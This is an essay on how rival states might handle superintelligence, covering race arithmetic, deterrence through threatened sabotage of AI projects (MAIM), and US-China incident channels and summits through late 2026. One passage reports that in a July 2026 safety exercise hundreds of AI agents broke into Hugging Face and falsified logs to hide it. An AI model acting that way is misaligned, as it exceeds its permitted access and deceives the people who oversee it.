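In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government builds superintelligence because it sees a 10 per cent risk of disaster if it goes ahead and a 20 per cent risk if it holds back. An agreement changes the decision only if it brings the risk of holding back below the risk of going ahead.

The first row of this table is the original example, and the other figures are illustrations.

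| Situation | Risk if America builds (r) | Risk if it holds back (q) | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10% | 20% | Build |
| A weak agreement | 10% | 12% | Build |
| A strong agreement | 10% | 5% | Hold back |
| A strong agreement, after progress on safety | 4% | 5% | Build |

The weak agreement removes nearly half the risk of a Chinese superintelligence but doesn't change the decision. The last row is awkward for supporters of a treaty, because if researchers use the time the treaty gains to make superintelligence safer to build, the treaty has to become stricter to stay worthwhile.

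The risk that remains under an agreement is the chance that the rival cheats multiplied by the chance that a cheating rival finishes before anyone stops it. If those chances are 40 per cent and 50 per cent, the remaining risk is 20 per cent, no better than with no agreement. But if inspectors could get violations stopped 19 times in 20, the remaining risk would be only 5 per cent, even if the rival were certain to cheat. So even if China would cheat, that alone does not settle whether an agreement would lower the risk.

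A lead is also valuable because it gives a country time to work on safety. Suppose that six months of this work would cut America's own risk from 10 per cent to 5. If America is two years ahead, the chance that China gets there first in those months might be 2 per cent. Waiting then carries a total risk of about 7 per cent, which is lower than the 10 per cent risk of building at once. If America is only two months ahead, the chance that China gets there first might be 40 per cent, and waiting would be much riskier than building at once. A lead is therefore as much a reason to wait as to press on, and a government that rules out any pause gets none of this benefit.

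The argument for building depends heavily on counting Chinese dominance as no better than losing control of AI. If a Chinese project would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, America should hold back if it thinks Chinese dominance is less than about 44 per cent as bad as a loss of control. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the first atomic test destroying the atmosphere. A government that took the same view of AI would not build superintelligence. The example also leaves out any benefits superintelligence might bring, which would make building more attractive, and the danger of war, which would make it less so.

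### A lead that invites attack

The main objection to staying ahead is the danger of preventive attack. Aschenbrenner concedes this danger, writing that, at least initially, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". He expects states to want to disable each other's data centres before anyone pulls irreversibly ahead. If we add such an attack to the example, and assume it would end the American project and be as bad as a loss of control, holding back becomes the safer choice once the chance of attack exceeds 11 per cent. If the attack would be only half as bad, the chance would have to exceed 25 per cent.

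China's belief that it can catch up may make it less willing to accept limits on AI, but it also makes an attack less tempting. If the American lead grew much larger, China might become more willing to make a deal but also more tempted to attack.

Secrecy may be hard to maintain, though it might let America finish before anyone reacted. Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project despite its wartime security. After the Super Intelligence Force first met, Clayton called commercial and state espionage "realities", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. Secrecy also works against Aschenbrenner's plan for a deal, because China will not concede a race unless it can see that it is losing.

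The defensive interceptors and drones that Aschenbrenner describes would be products of superintelligence, so they would come too late to protect the project building it. Frelinger and Mueller's proposal for a resilient AI industry avoids this problem because it relies on surviving an attack. A shield against nuclear retaliation would be much more provocative than a resilient industry. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists think stability depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other, so an American shield could look to them like the bid for dominance they fear.

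America could also rely on its nuclear weapons to deter an attack on its data centres, though Katzke and Futerman doubt that this would prevent a limited cyber or conventional attack. And if nuclear weapons can still deter a state that has superintelligence, then superintelligence is not decisive, and America has much less need to be first. If they cannot, China's own deterrent will soon be useless, and America will have to deter China during the months when China has most to lose by waiting.

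The remaining possibility is that the leading country uses its lead with restraint. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference is meant partly to head off a last desperate attack, but he would make it when America was about to become strong enough to break its word without penalty. Chinese leaders would also remember Trump's talk of "unchallenged" dominance. They could trust an offer more if it came while they could still retaliate or catch up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which wants AI companies to pace their development, comes closer to proposing this in NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). He would keep the American lead, partly by restricting chip exports, and still cooperate with China on shared dangers, as the United States did with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. But the United States and the Soviet Union could each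 destroy the other, so neither had to trust a rival that had already won.

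## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists doubt that rivals will agree to stop or that either can safely win. They propose that each state threaten to sabotage any project that looks likely to give the other a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. Their strategy also aims to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists and to keep America competitive, but it relies on deterrence to stop any great power from dominating the rest.

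### How the threat would work

The argument builds on the motive for preventive attack, adding that a state has reason to disable a rival's project whether or not the rival can control what it builds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) do not expect promises of peaceful use to remove that motive. If every great power reasons this way, each can expect its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, so none should find the attempt worthwhile.

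Advocates of deterrence worry most about an attempt at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research needed to build their successors. Like advocates of mutual restraint, they warn that this feedback loop could produce a large lead, a loss of control, or both.

States would spy on each other and respond in rising steps. They would start with covert interference in a rival's training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds two uses for this escalation ladder. It gives the target several chances to back down, and it lets an attacker who is unsure whether mild measures will work find out before trying harsher ones.

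Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to keep the arrangement stable. States would tell each other which projects they would treat as threats, and would learn to distinguish dangerous projects from sites that only run consumer services. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and eventually open their sites to inspection. They would also avoid protecting their projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a bid for dominance, which means leaving some of their most valuable machines exposed.

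Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is not always clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Hendrycks and his co-authors mean it as both. They predict that great powers will sabotage each other's projects whatever anyone advises, and they recommend that governments make this tendency more orderly. The prediction could be right and the recommendation still wrong, if organising the threat made attacks more likely.

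RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives the prediction some theoretical support. It models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but both end up sabotaging each other. Adding superweapons, pre-emptive strikes or repeated play makes the rivalry worse, although repetition helps cooperation in many games because players can punish cheating later. The result depends on the payoffs the model assumes, and nothing in it suggests that mutual sabotage would lead to a better outcome.

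### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff that results when both sides have second-strike capability. The two differ at every step.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What it deters | Using nuclear weapons | Building AI that could dominate other states |
| How a state detects a breach | Sensors pick up missiles in flight | Spies or inspectors judge how far a project has advanced |
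| Whether the response can succeed | Enough weapons survive a first strike to devastate the attacker | Sabotage may delay a project without ending it |
| What follows | Both countries lie in ruins | The project loses time, and its owner may retaliate or start again |

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM calls for action beforehand. Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides must stay ready to strike first.

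Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM and nuclear deterrence are structured differently, but say critics apply the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM does not need forces that can survive a first strike, because it does not rely on retaliation. The victim also does not have to know who sabotaged its project, because the prospect of losing the project is itself a deterrent. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also ask less of MAIM than of nuclear deterrence, since it only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

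The comparison with Iran is closer than the one with MAD, but it is less reassuring, because America is far stronger than Iran, while the United States and China could each do the other enormous damage in return. The claim that attribution doesn't matter is also hard to reconcile with an escalation ladder. Sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault may slow a project, but an early attack can only serve as a warning if the rival realises that the damage was deliberate and has some idea who caused it.

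### Seeing the danger in time

To sabotage a project at the right moment, a state has to know how far the project has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that a state could know this. Outsiders can try to count chips and data centres, but these are a poor guide to progress that comes from better algorithms. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

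A government could overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might overlook a powerful new model design and respond too late. A country that responds too late could lose its independence, so a frightened government would rather risk attacking by mistake. Its rival would know this and might strike first. Spying adds to the danger, because agents who monitor a project can also steal from it, and each side has a motive to spread false evidence that it is behind.

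Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think large projects are hard to hide, because the most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too big and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies was also weak when they wrote. They cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react.

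They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM, but a public threat of sabotage could still increase it by giving laboratories another reason to conceal their progress. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want American companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because China would then be less able to see what they were doing. But weak security also lets rivals steal models. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counts such theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. Yet a model that is easy for Chinese spies to steal may be easy for others to steal too, which would undermine the aim of keeping dangerous AI from terrorists.

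Hendrycks and Khoja do not directly answer the objection that better algorithms could make large data centres unnecessary. A partial answer is that better algorithms also make large data centres more productive, so a country that wants to be far ahead will probably still use one. Running thousands of automated researchers also takes many chips. If dominance depends on the gap between rivals, watching the largest sites may be enough. But if a country needs only some fixed level of ability to build a decisive weapon, every gain in efficiency makes it possible to reach that level at smaller sites that are easier to hide.

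### Where to draw the line

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" because America might approach superintelligence so gradually that China never finds a moment that justifies an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous research rather than research in which AI assists people. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a state could react. Very little might separate the permitted use of AI to write software from a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. Even a developer trying to stay on the right side of the line might find it difficult, because a model that is better at programming is likely to be better at AI research too, developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be, and they can add to its abilities after the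 main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney makes a similar point about Russia, which would probably intrude more boldly on NATO airspace if it were sure that nobody would shoot down its aircraft.

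In both cases, though, the offender knows its act is hostile and is unsure only how much the other side will tolerate. A company that automates more of its research each month is doing its ordinary business. It may cross a rival's line without noticing, or its government may stop harmless work for fear of crossing one. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a vague threshold such as "AGI" would be useless, and want governments to refine their lines in continuing talks. If the talks fail, early acts of sabotage would show where the line is, but only after the target had been attacked.

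Inspections would make the lines easier to monitor, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach it cannot detect, and it needs inspections to detect one. Without them, it might have to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which other states would resist as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage and add inspections later, so their reply depends on how much spies can learn before inspections begin.

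### What sabotage could achieve

A state might see the danger in time and still fail to stop it. MIRI points out that developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises on AI races, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. MIRI admits this is a limited sample. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

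Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about the means of sabotage. They think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, and that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would take so much time and effort that its owner would lose ground.

Another objection applies even if sabotage usually works. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, in a RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. It may therefore see little reason not to try. Let s be the chance that sabotage stops the project, V the value of success, and c what the state loses if sabotage stops it, compared with never having tried. Trying is worthwhile if (1 − s)V is greater than sc, so the threat deters only if

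s > V / (V + c)

If failure brings no extra loss (c = 0), only certain failure will deter. If the extra loss is a quarter of what success is worth, sabotage has to work more than 80 per cent of the time to deter. If sabotage works only 20 per cent of the time, the extra loss has to be more than four times what success is worth.

Success could mean dominating the world, so the loss of the investment alone is unlikely to be enough to deter a state. MIRI therefore expects MAIM to slide from denial, where the threat is to make the project fail, to punishment, where the attacker also hits targets unrelated to AI. Punishment raises c, but it also makes a wider war more likely. Leaders who dislike risk would be easier to deter than the formula suggests, while those who believed their rival was about to dominate them would be harder to deter.

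Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less dangerous methods if the threats were aimed at the most dangerous ones. If it pressed on and rejected talks, others would learn that it was hostile. Such threats would slow a bid for dominance, but a delay prevents a decisive advantage only if others use the time to catch up or reach an agreement. If both sides slow each other equally, the leader keeps its lead.

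### Whether the threat would bring war

A state that threatens sabotage may itself be deterred by the prospect of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and they expect a missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. If Washington expected them to make that choice, China's threat would not restrain it. China could make the threat more convincing, for instance by preparing forces to carry it out, but that would also make a false alarm more dangerous. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that the result would be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

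Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this view eventually, as they did mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but a government whose data centres have been sabotaged may retaliate even if most of the world thinks the attack was justified.

Delaney has tried to quantify this argument, with China as the saboteur and America as the leader. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If that sabotage happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that America will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney describes as the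 chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more. But as he defines them, the first two steps already include that delay, so its chance is 42 per cent, and 25 per cent is the chance that America also backs down.

The other 17 per cent matters more for the risk of war, because it covers cases in which China attacks, America loses at least six months, and America still refuses to give way. There are two such confrontations for every three in which America yields. Not all of them would end in war, since America might continue in better-protected sites. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they illustrate how someone can think sabotage fairly likely to work and still expect it to be very dangerous.

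America could also refuse to accept its vulnerability. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it would protect its AI projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation. Mazarr, like Frelinger and Mueller, would protect data centres, but he would also have both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI.

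Protecting data centres is therefore stabilising under one strategy but provocative under the other. If AI cannot give anyone a decisive advantage, protection removes a temptation to attack and has little downside. But if it can, a rival that sees a project being protected may think it must stop the project before the protection is complete.

### From threats to an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence could lead to cooperation. States will be reluctant to let inspectors in without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage could provide one. To avoid sabotage, a state could prove that its data centres were doing nothing forbidden. Wary governments would also be unlikely to accept a halt in AI development unless they could detect violations and stop them. On this view, spying and the ability to sabotage are early versions of the verification and enforcement that a treaty would need.

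Fear could also have the opposite effect, because inspections that reveal where a project's critical machines are would also show a rival what to sabotage. Delaney thinks MAIM would become stable only with sound verification, since a state that could not tell whether its rival was complying would be under pressure to break out first. If he is right, MAIM would be most dangerous in its early years, when states would depend on it most.

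Some proposals would combine deterrence with control of computing power. MIRI wants states to draw their red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Factories and big data centres are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, and an earlier line leaves more time to respond, but countries would forgo some of the benefits of advanced AI. MIRI therefore accepts threats and objects mainly to making them so late. This is consistent with the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which allows military strikes. The commenter who defended MAIM suggests that states could agree to keep their computing power in a few large, visible sites even if technology no longer required it, so that both sides remained vulnerable.

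Under MAIM, the possibility of an attack is mainly what restrains a rival, so a state that lost its ability to sabotage would lose its protection. MAIM is therefore not an independent mechanism, and inspectors would not make it one if force remained the only penalty. The chip shut-off switches that Scher and colleagues mention come closer, because each side could stop the other without relying on its own lead or on missiles, at least for chips that had the switch.

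Critics of MAIM say that it raises the risk of war in order to prevent dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja deny that it adds to the risk, because they think states would attack threatening projects anyway, with less warning and fewer rules. Their case is strong if leaders already believe that superintelligence would be decisive and are preparing to act on that belief. Mazarr sees little sign of this. He writes that American officials assume they can stay ahead, and that most reports say Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, teaching both governments to regard a rival's data centre as a threat to their survival could create a new danger.

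The threat also has to come with an offer of mutual limits. Delaney expects that America would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, but that a China worried enough to use sabotage would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for American restraint. American leaders might find this bargain hard to defend at home, because opponents could call it giving in to blackmail. Delaney suggests that the leaders could say they were slowing down because of their own safety concerns. A bargain between America and China would still leave out Russia, which cannot compete in AI and so may have more reason than China to use sabotage.

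## The case for limited agreements between rivals who keep competing

Supporters of limited agreements want rivals to agree on preventing what neither side wants, such as accidents, false alarms and misread signals, while they keep competing over everything else. They take no position on who, if anyone, may build superintelligence, a question that divides advocates of restraint, of staying ahead and of deterrence.

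During the Biden administration, Horowitz and Kahn, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argued that the United States should cooperate with other countries on military AI to make inadvertent conflict less likely "while still pursuing US military leadership". In 2023 the AI company OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures for general-purpose models. Participants discussed crisis hotlines, incident reports, published descriptions of how models behave, watermarks for AI-generated content, joint testing and exercises, and shared data sets and evaluations.

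Measures such as hotlines require much less trust than a halt in development. A state that halts alone may fall behind, while one that staffs a hotline its rival never answers loses only the cost of the staff. Governments also have little reason to cheat on these measures, since an accidental war rarely helps anyone.

This argument works better for some measures than for others. A government could welcome its rival's warnings about AI accidents but keep quiet about its own accidents, because an honest report reveals weaknesses and may be embarrassing. A rule that a person must approve every attack slows each attack, so a state that secretly ignored it might be able to fire first.

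### Why arms control fits AI badly

Limited agreements look more attractive if stronger ones are unattainable. Kreps and colleagues broadly agree that traditional arms control is ill suited to AGI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain this by placing AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs installations that outsiders can observe. AI is used throughout the civilian economy and the armed forces, and its military and civilian uses often look the same. To distinguish military uses from civilian ones, inspectors would have to see a great many military and commercial secrets.

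Vaynman and Volpe would therefore try to make military AI recognisable rather than limit AI as a whole. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, such as verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for systems that met the standards, outsiders could lose access to lucrative markets, and states would help them comply. The volume's editors praise the proposal for replacing a seemingly intractable technical problem with a political one.

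The cartel could prevent a government from mistaking its rival's commercial data centre for a military project, which is one of the errors that critics of MAIM fear. But a state planning a surprise would have a strong reason to pass off its military AI as civilian, so the cartel would have to enforce its standards against the members best able to evade them. Labelling systems as civilian or military would also be less useful for AGI than for weapons, because a general system built for office work might be able to do military research on the same hardware.

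In her own chapter, Sarah Kreps argues instead for sharing information without slowing down. She thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure what their rivals can do or intend. A faster, more transparent race might be safer, she argues, because states would form consistent expectations and a shared understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. He wants baseline standards, backed by verification and incentives. If he is right, an agreement that doesn't slow the race will leave in place a major cause of the accidents it is meant to manage. The transparency Kreps wants may also be hard to get, since competitors have reasons to hide what they can do.

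### From Switzerland to Beijing

American and Chinese leaders first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI at Woodside, California, in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency channel, and the two governments arranged talks in Switzerland for 2024. A large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but four attendees told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed the worry about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls. The talks produced no joint statement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally suspects a trap in any American proposal for limits.

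In November 2024, Biden and Xi reached a first agreement in Peru, which the Los Angeles Times describes as a promise to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The wording the governments published affirms only that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is narrower, because command and control also includes the sensors and communications that warn leaders of an attack. A faulty AI system could raise a false alarm there even if a person still made the final decision. The two leaders did not define human control or provide any way to check it.

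Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but he found them uninterested. By his account, that changed in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had just unveiled Mythos, a model that many in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the two sides had quietly discussed reviving the emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. One senior American official said Washington wanted to open a conversation but had not yet decided what form the channel would take or how formal it would be.

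A larger agreement had little political support in the United States. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

The White House's published results of the Beijing summit do not mention AI, though the presidents may have discussed it. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, and announces two new boards to handle trade and investment.

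### The September dialogue and incident channel

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the administration's dealings with China, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, mainly to discuss trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its headline and its last sentence. Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and both governments then published commitments on AI.

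*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both governments' announcements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and an agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same words, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI" and promised the next exchange "in" November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes a statement in which China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but did not adopt it. The choice between "SI" and "AI" is mostly a matter of taste, and "incident" will be harder to define.

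The two armed forces separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel in a confrontation at sea or over Taiwan, but in September they had only promised to sign it.

Officials described the dialogue's purpose in more detail than the texts did. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the presidents had agreed to use it to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested the dialogue might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state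 actors. His examples are dangers that both governments face from machines or third parties, and do not include how either country's armed forces might use AI against the other.

The agreement left nearly all the practical questions open. Arab48's *Washington and Beijing open a communication channel for "super intelligence" incidents* (2026) points out that the White House did not say in its text how the channel would operate, which agencies would run it or which types of incident would call for its use. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other.

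Experts who spoke to VOA suggested some answers. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said that both countries' leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command and control.

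Triolo's trigger would probably produce many more calls than Chan's. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. If they had broken into a Chinese company's systems instead, Triolo's trigger would clearly have applied. Under Chan's, American officials would first have had to judge how much damage the agents had done.

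A warning would also require several steps. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital, the company would have to notice and tell the US government, which would have to judge the incident serious enough to report and then persuade Beijing that it was an accident. The September agreement provides only for that conversation with Beijing. Triolo said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other country, and probably dedicated technical staff.

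Persuading the other side could be the hardest step. A government that had just discovered an intruder would want evidence, perhaps including records of what the agent had done and why. From the same records, the victim could learn how to attack the agent's developer or what the developer's best systems can do. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that whether it lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

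### What the two sides said in November

In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent described what he expected from the dialogue. The two countries would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned that there should be "no illusions" about their differences. The Treasury released his prepared text, so these expectations are in writing, but only on the American side. He did not give the missing details of the incident channel.

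Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The published account does not present this as a new agreement or mention military decisions.

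Bessent went further the next day in a CNBC interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He then said, more narrowly, that no major operation should start without human involvement.

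The first version would forbid a ship's defences from shooting down an incoming missile without waiting for an order, because the machine would be making a military decision. The last version would allow it, because shooting down a missile is hardly launching a major operation. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contains any of these versions. In Shenzhen, the leaders did issue a written declaration with Vladimir Putin that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

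Even the narrow version requires the governments to define which operations count as major and how much a person has to do, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer with three seconds to press a button is involved in the decision but may not be making it. Liao also thought that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. Without these, negotiators will struggle to say which decisions most need a person.

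On his return to Washington, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. China's foreign ministry announced only that the two countries would draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, and gave no details or timeline, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

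There seems to have been no separate session of the AI dialogue by 25 November, although both governments had promised an exchange that month. They may have meant the leaders' own conversation in Shenzhen. Trade talks moved faster. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that officials from the new board held their first talks on agriculture in Beijing on 23 and 24 November.

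### What a rival could still build

The main objection to limited agreements is that they don't limit a rival's capability. Either country could answer every call on the incident channel, keep a human in charge of every major operation, and still build an AI system able to dominate the other. Bessent presented this as a strength, insisting that the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. Trump told reporters the next day that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believed him could still attack a rival that was about to win, and no incident channel would restrain a rival that had already pulled ahead.

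Talks can also let one side play for time. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, told Reuters that this year's summits had served Xi's aim of dragging things out. Some Americans worry instead that China will plead weakness and win concessions, as they believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. That is a better argument against a treaty on AI development than against an incident channel, which requires neither side to give up any capability. The greater danger may be that leaders treat a channel as a solution and put off harder agreements.

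Supporters reply that limited agreements create the habits and contacts that later limits would need. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing should get into "a habit of talking" before an emergency arises. Sisson thought that even a modest result in November could be a foundation for more cooperation. Scher and colleagues, who want much stricter limits, accept part of this reasoning, since the path to a treaty they describe also begins with declarations, secure channels and information exchange.

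A channel could give governments more than contacts between officials. If they followed Triolo's advice and made companies report serious incidents, they would know more about what their own developers were doing, which they would need to know to enforce any later limit at home. They would also have practised agreeing on a threshold and deciding what evidence to share, in a setting where a mistake would do less harm than under a treaty. But they would gain these benefits only if they built the system needed to support the channel, and neither government has announced one.

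So far the diplomatic record gives the reply limited support. After the agreement in Peru, a change of president interrupted the dialogue for about 18 months, and alarm over a new model did more to revive it than any habit of talking. But the idea of human control survived. In 2024 it covered the decision to use nuclear weapons, and according to Bessent it now extends to all major military operations, although only the narrower 2024 promise is in writing.

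The new contacts also depend on officials who are negotiating trade. Bessent and He created the AI dialogue alongside those negotiations, and Bessent's department helped write November's chip rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Their dual roles give the dialogue senior attention and frequent meetings, with a fourth summit of the year expected in Miami in December, but also expose it to the dispute over export controls that dominated the talks in Switzerland. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that Washington appears to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. Supporters of limited agreements would accept that description. The arrangement will last only if Beijing finds the shared risks serious enough to keep discussing them with a government that is also trying to hold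 it back.

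## Whether a lead in AI can become a decisive advantage

People who argue for racing, for a halt or for threatened sabotage all assume that a lead in AI could let one country dominate the others. For that to happen, the leader's AI would first have to speed up AI research enough to turn a small lead into a large one. The leader would then have to use its better AI to design better weapons, and build enough of them before its rivals caught up. Finally, those weapons would have to defeat a country that can retaliate with nuclear missiles. The evidence gets weaker at each step, because researchers can measure the gap between today's models but have no such war to study.

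### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests of AI models into one index. In its figures, which appear to end in December 2025, every model at the top of the index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

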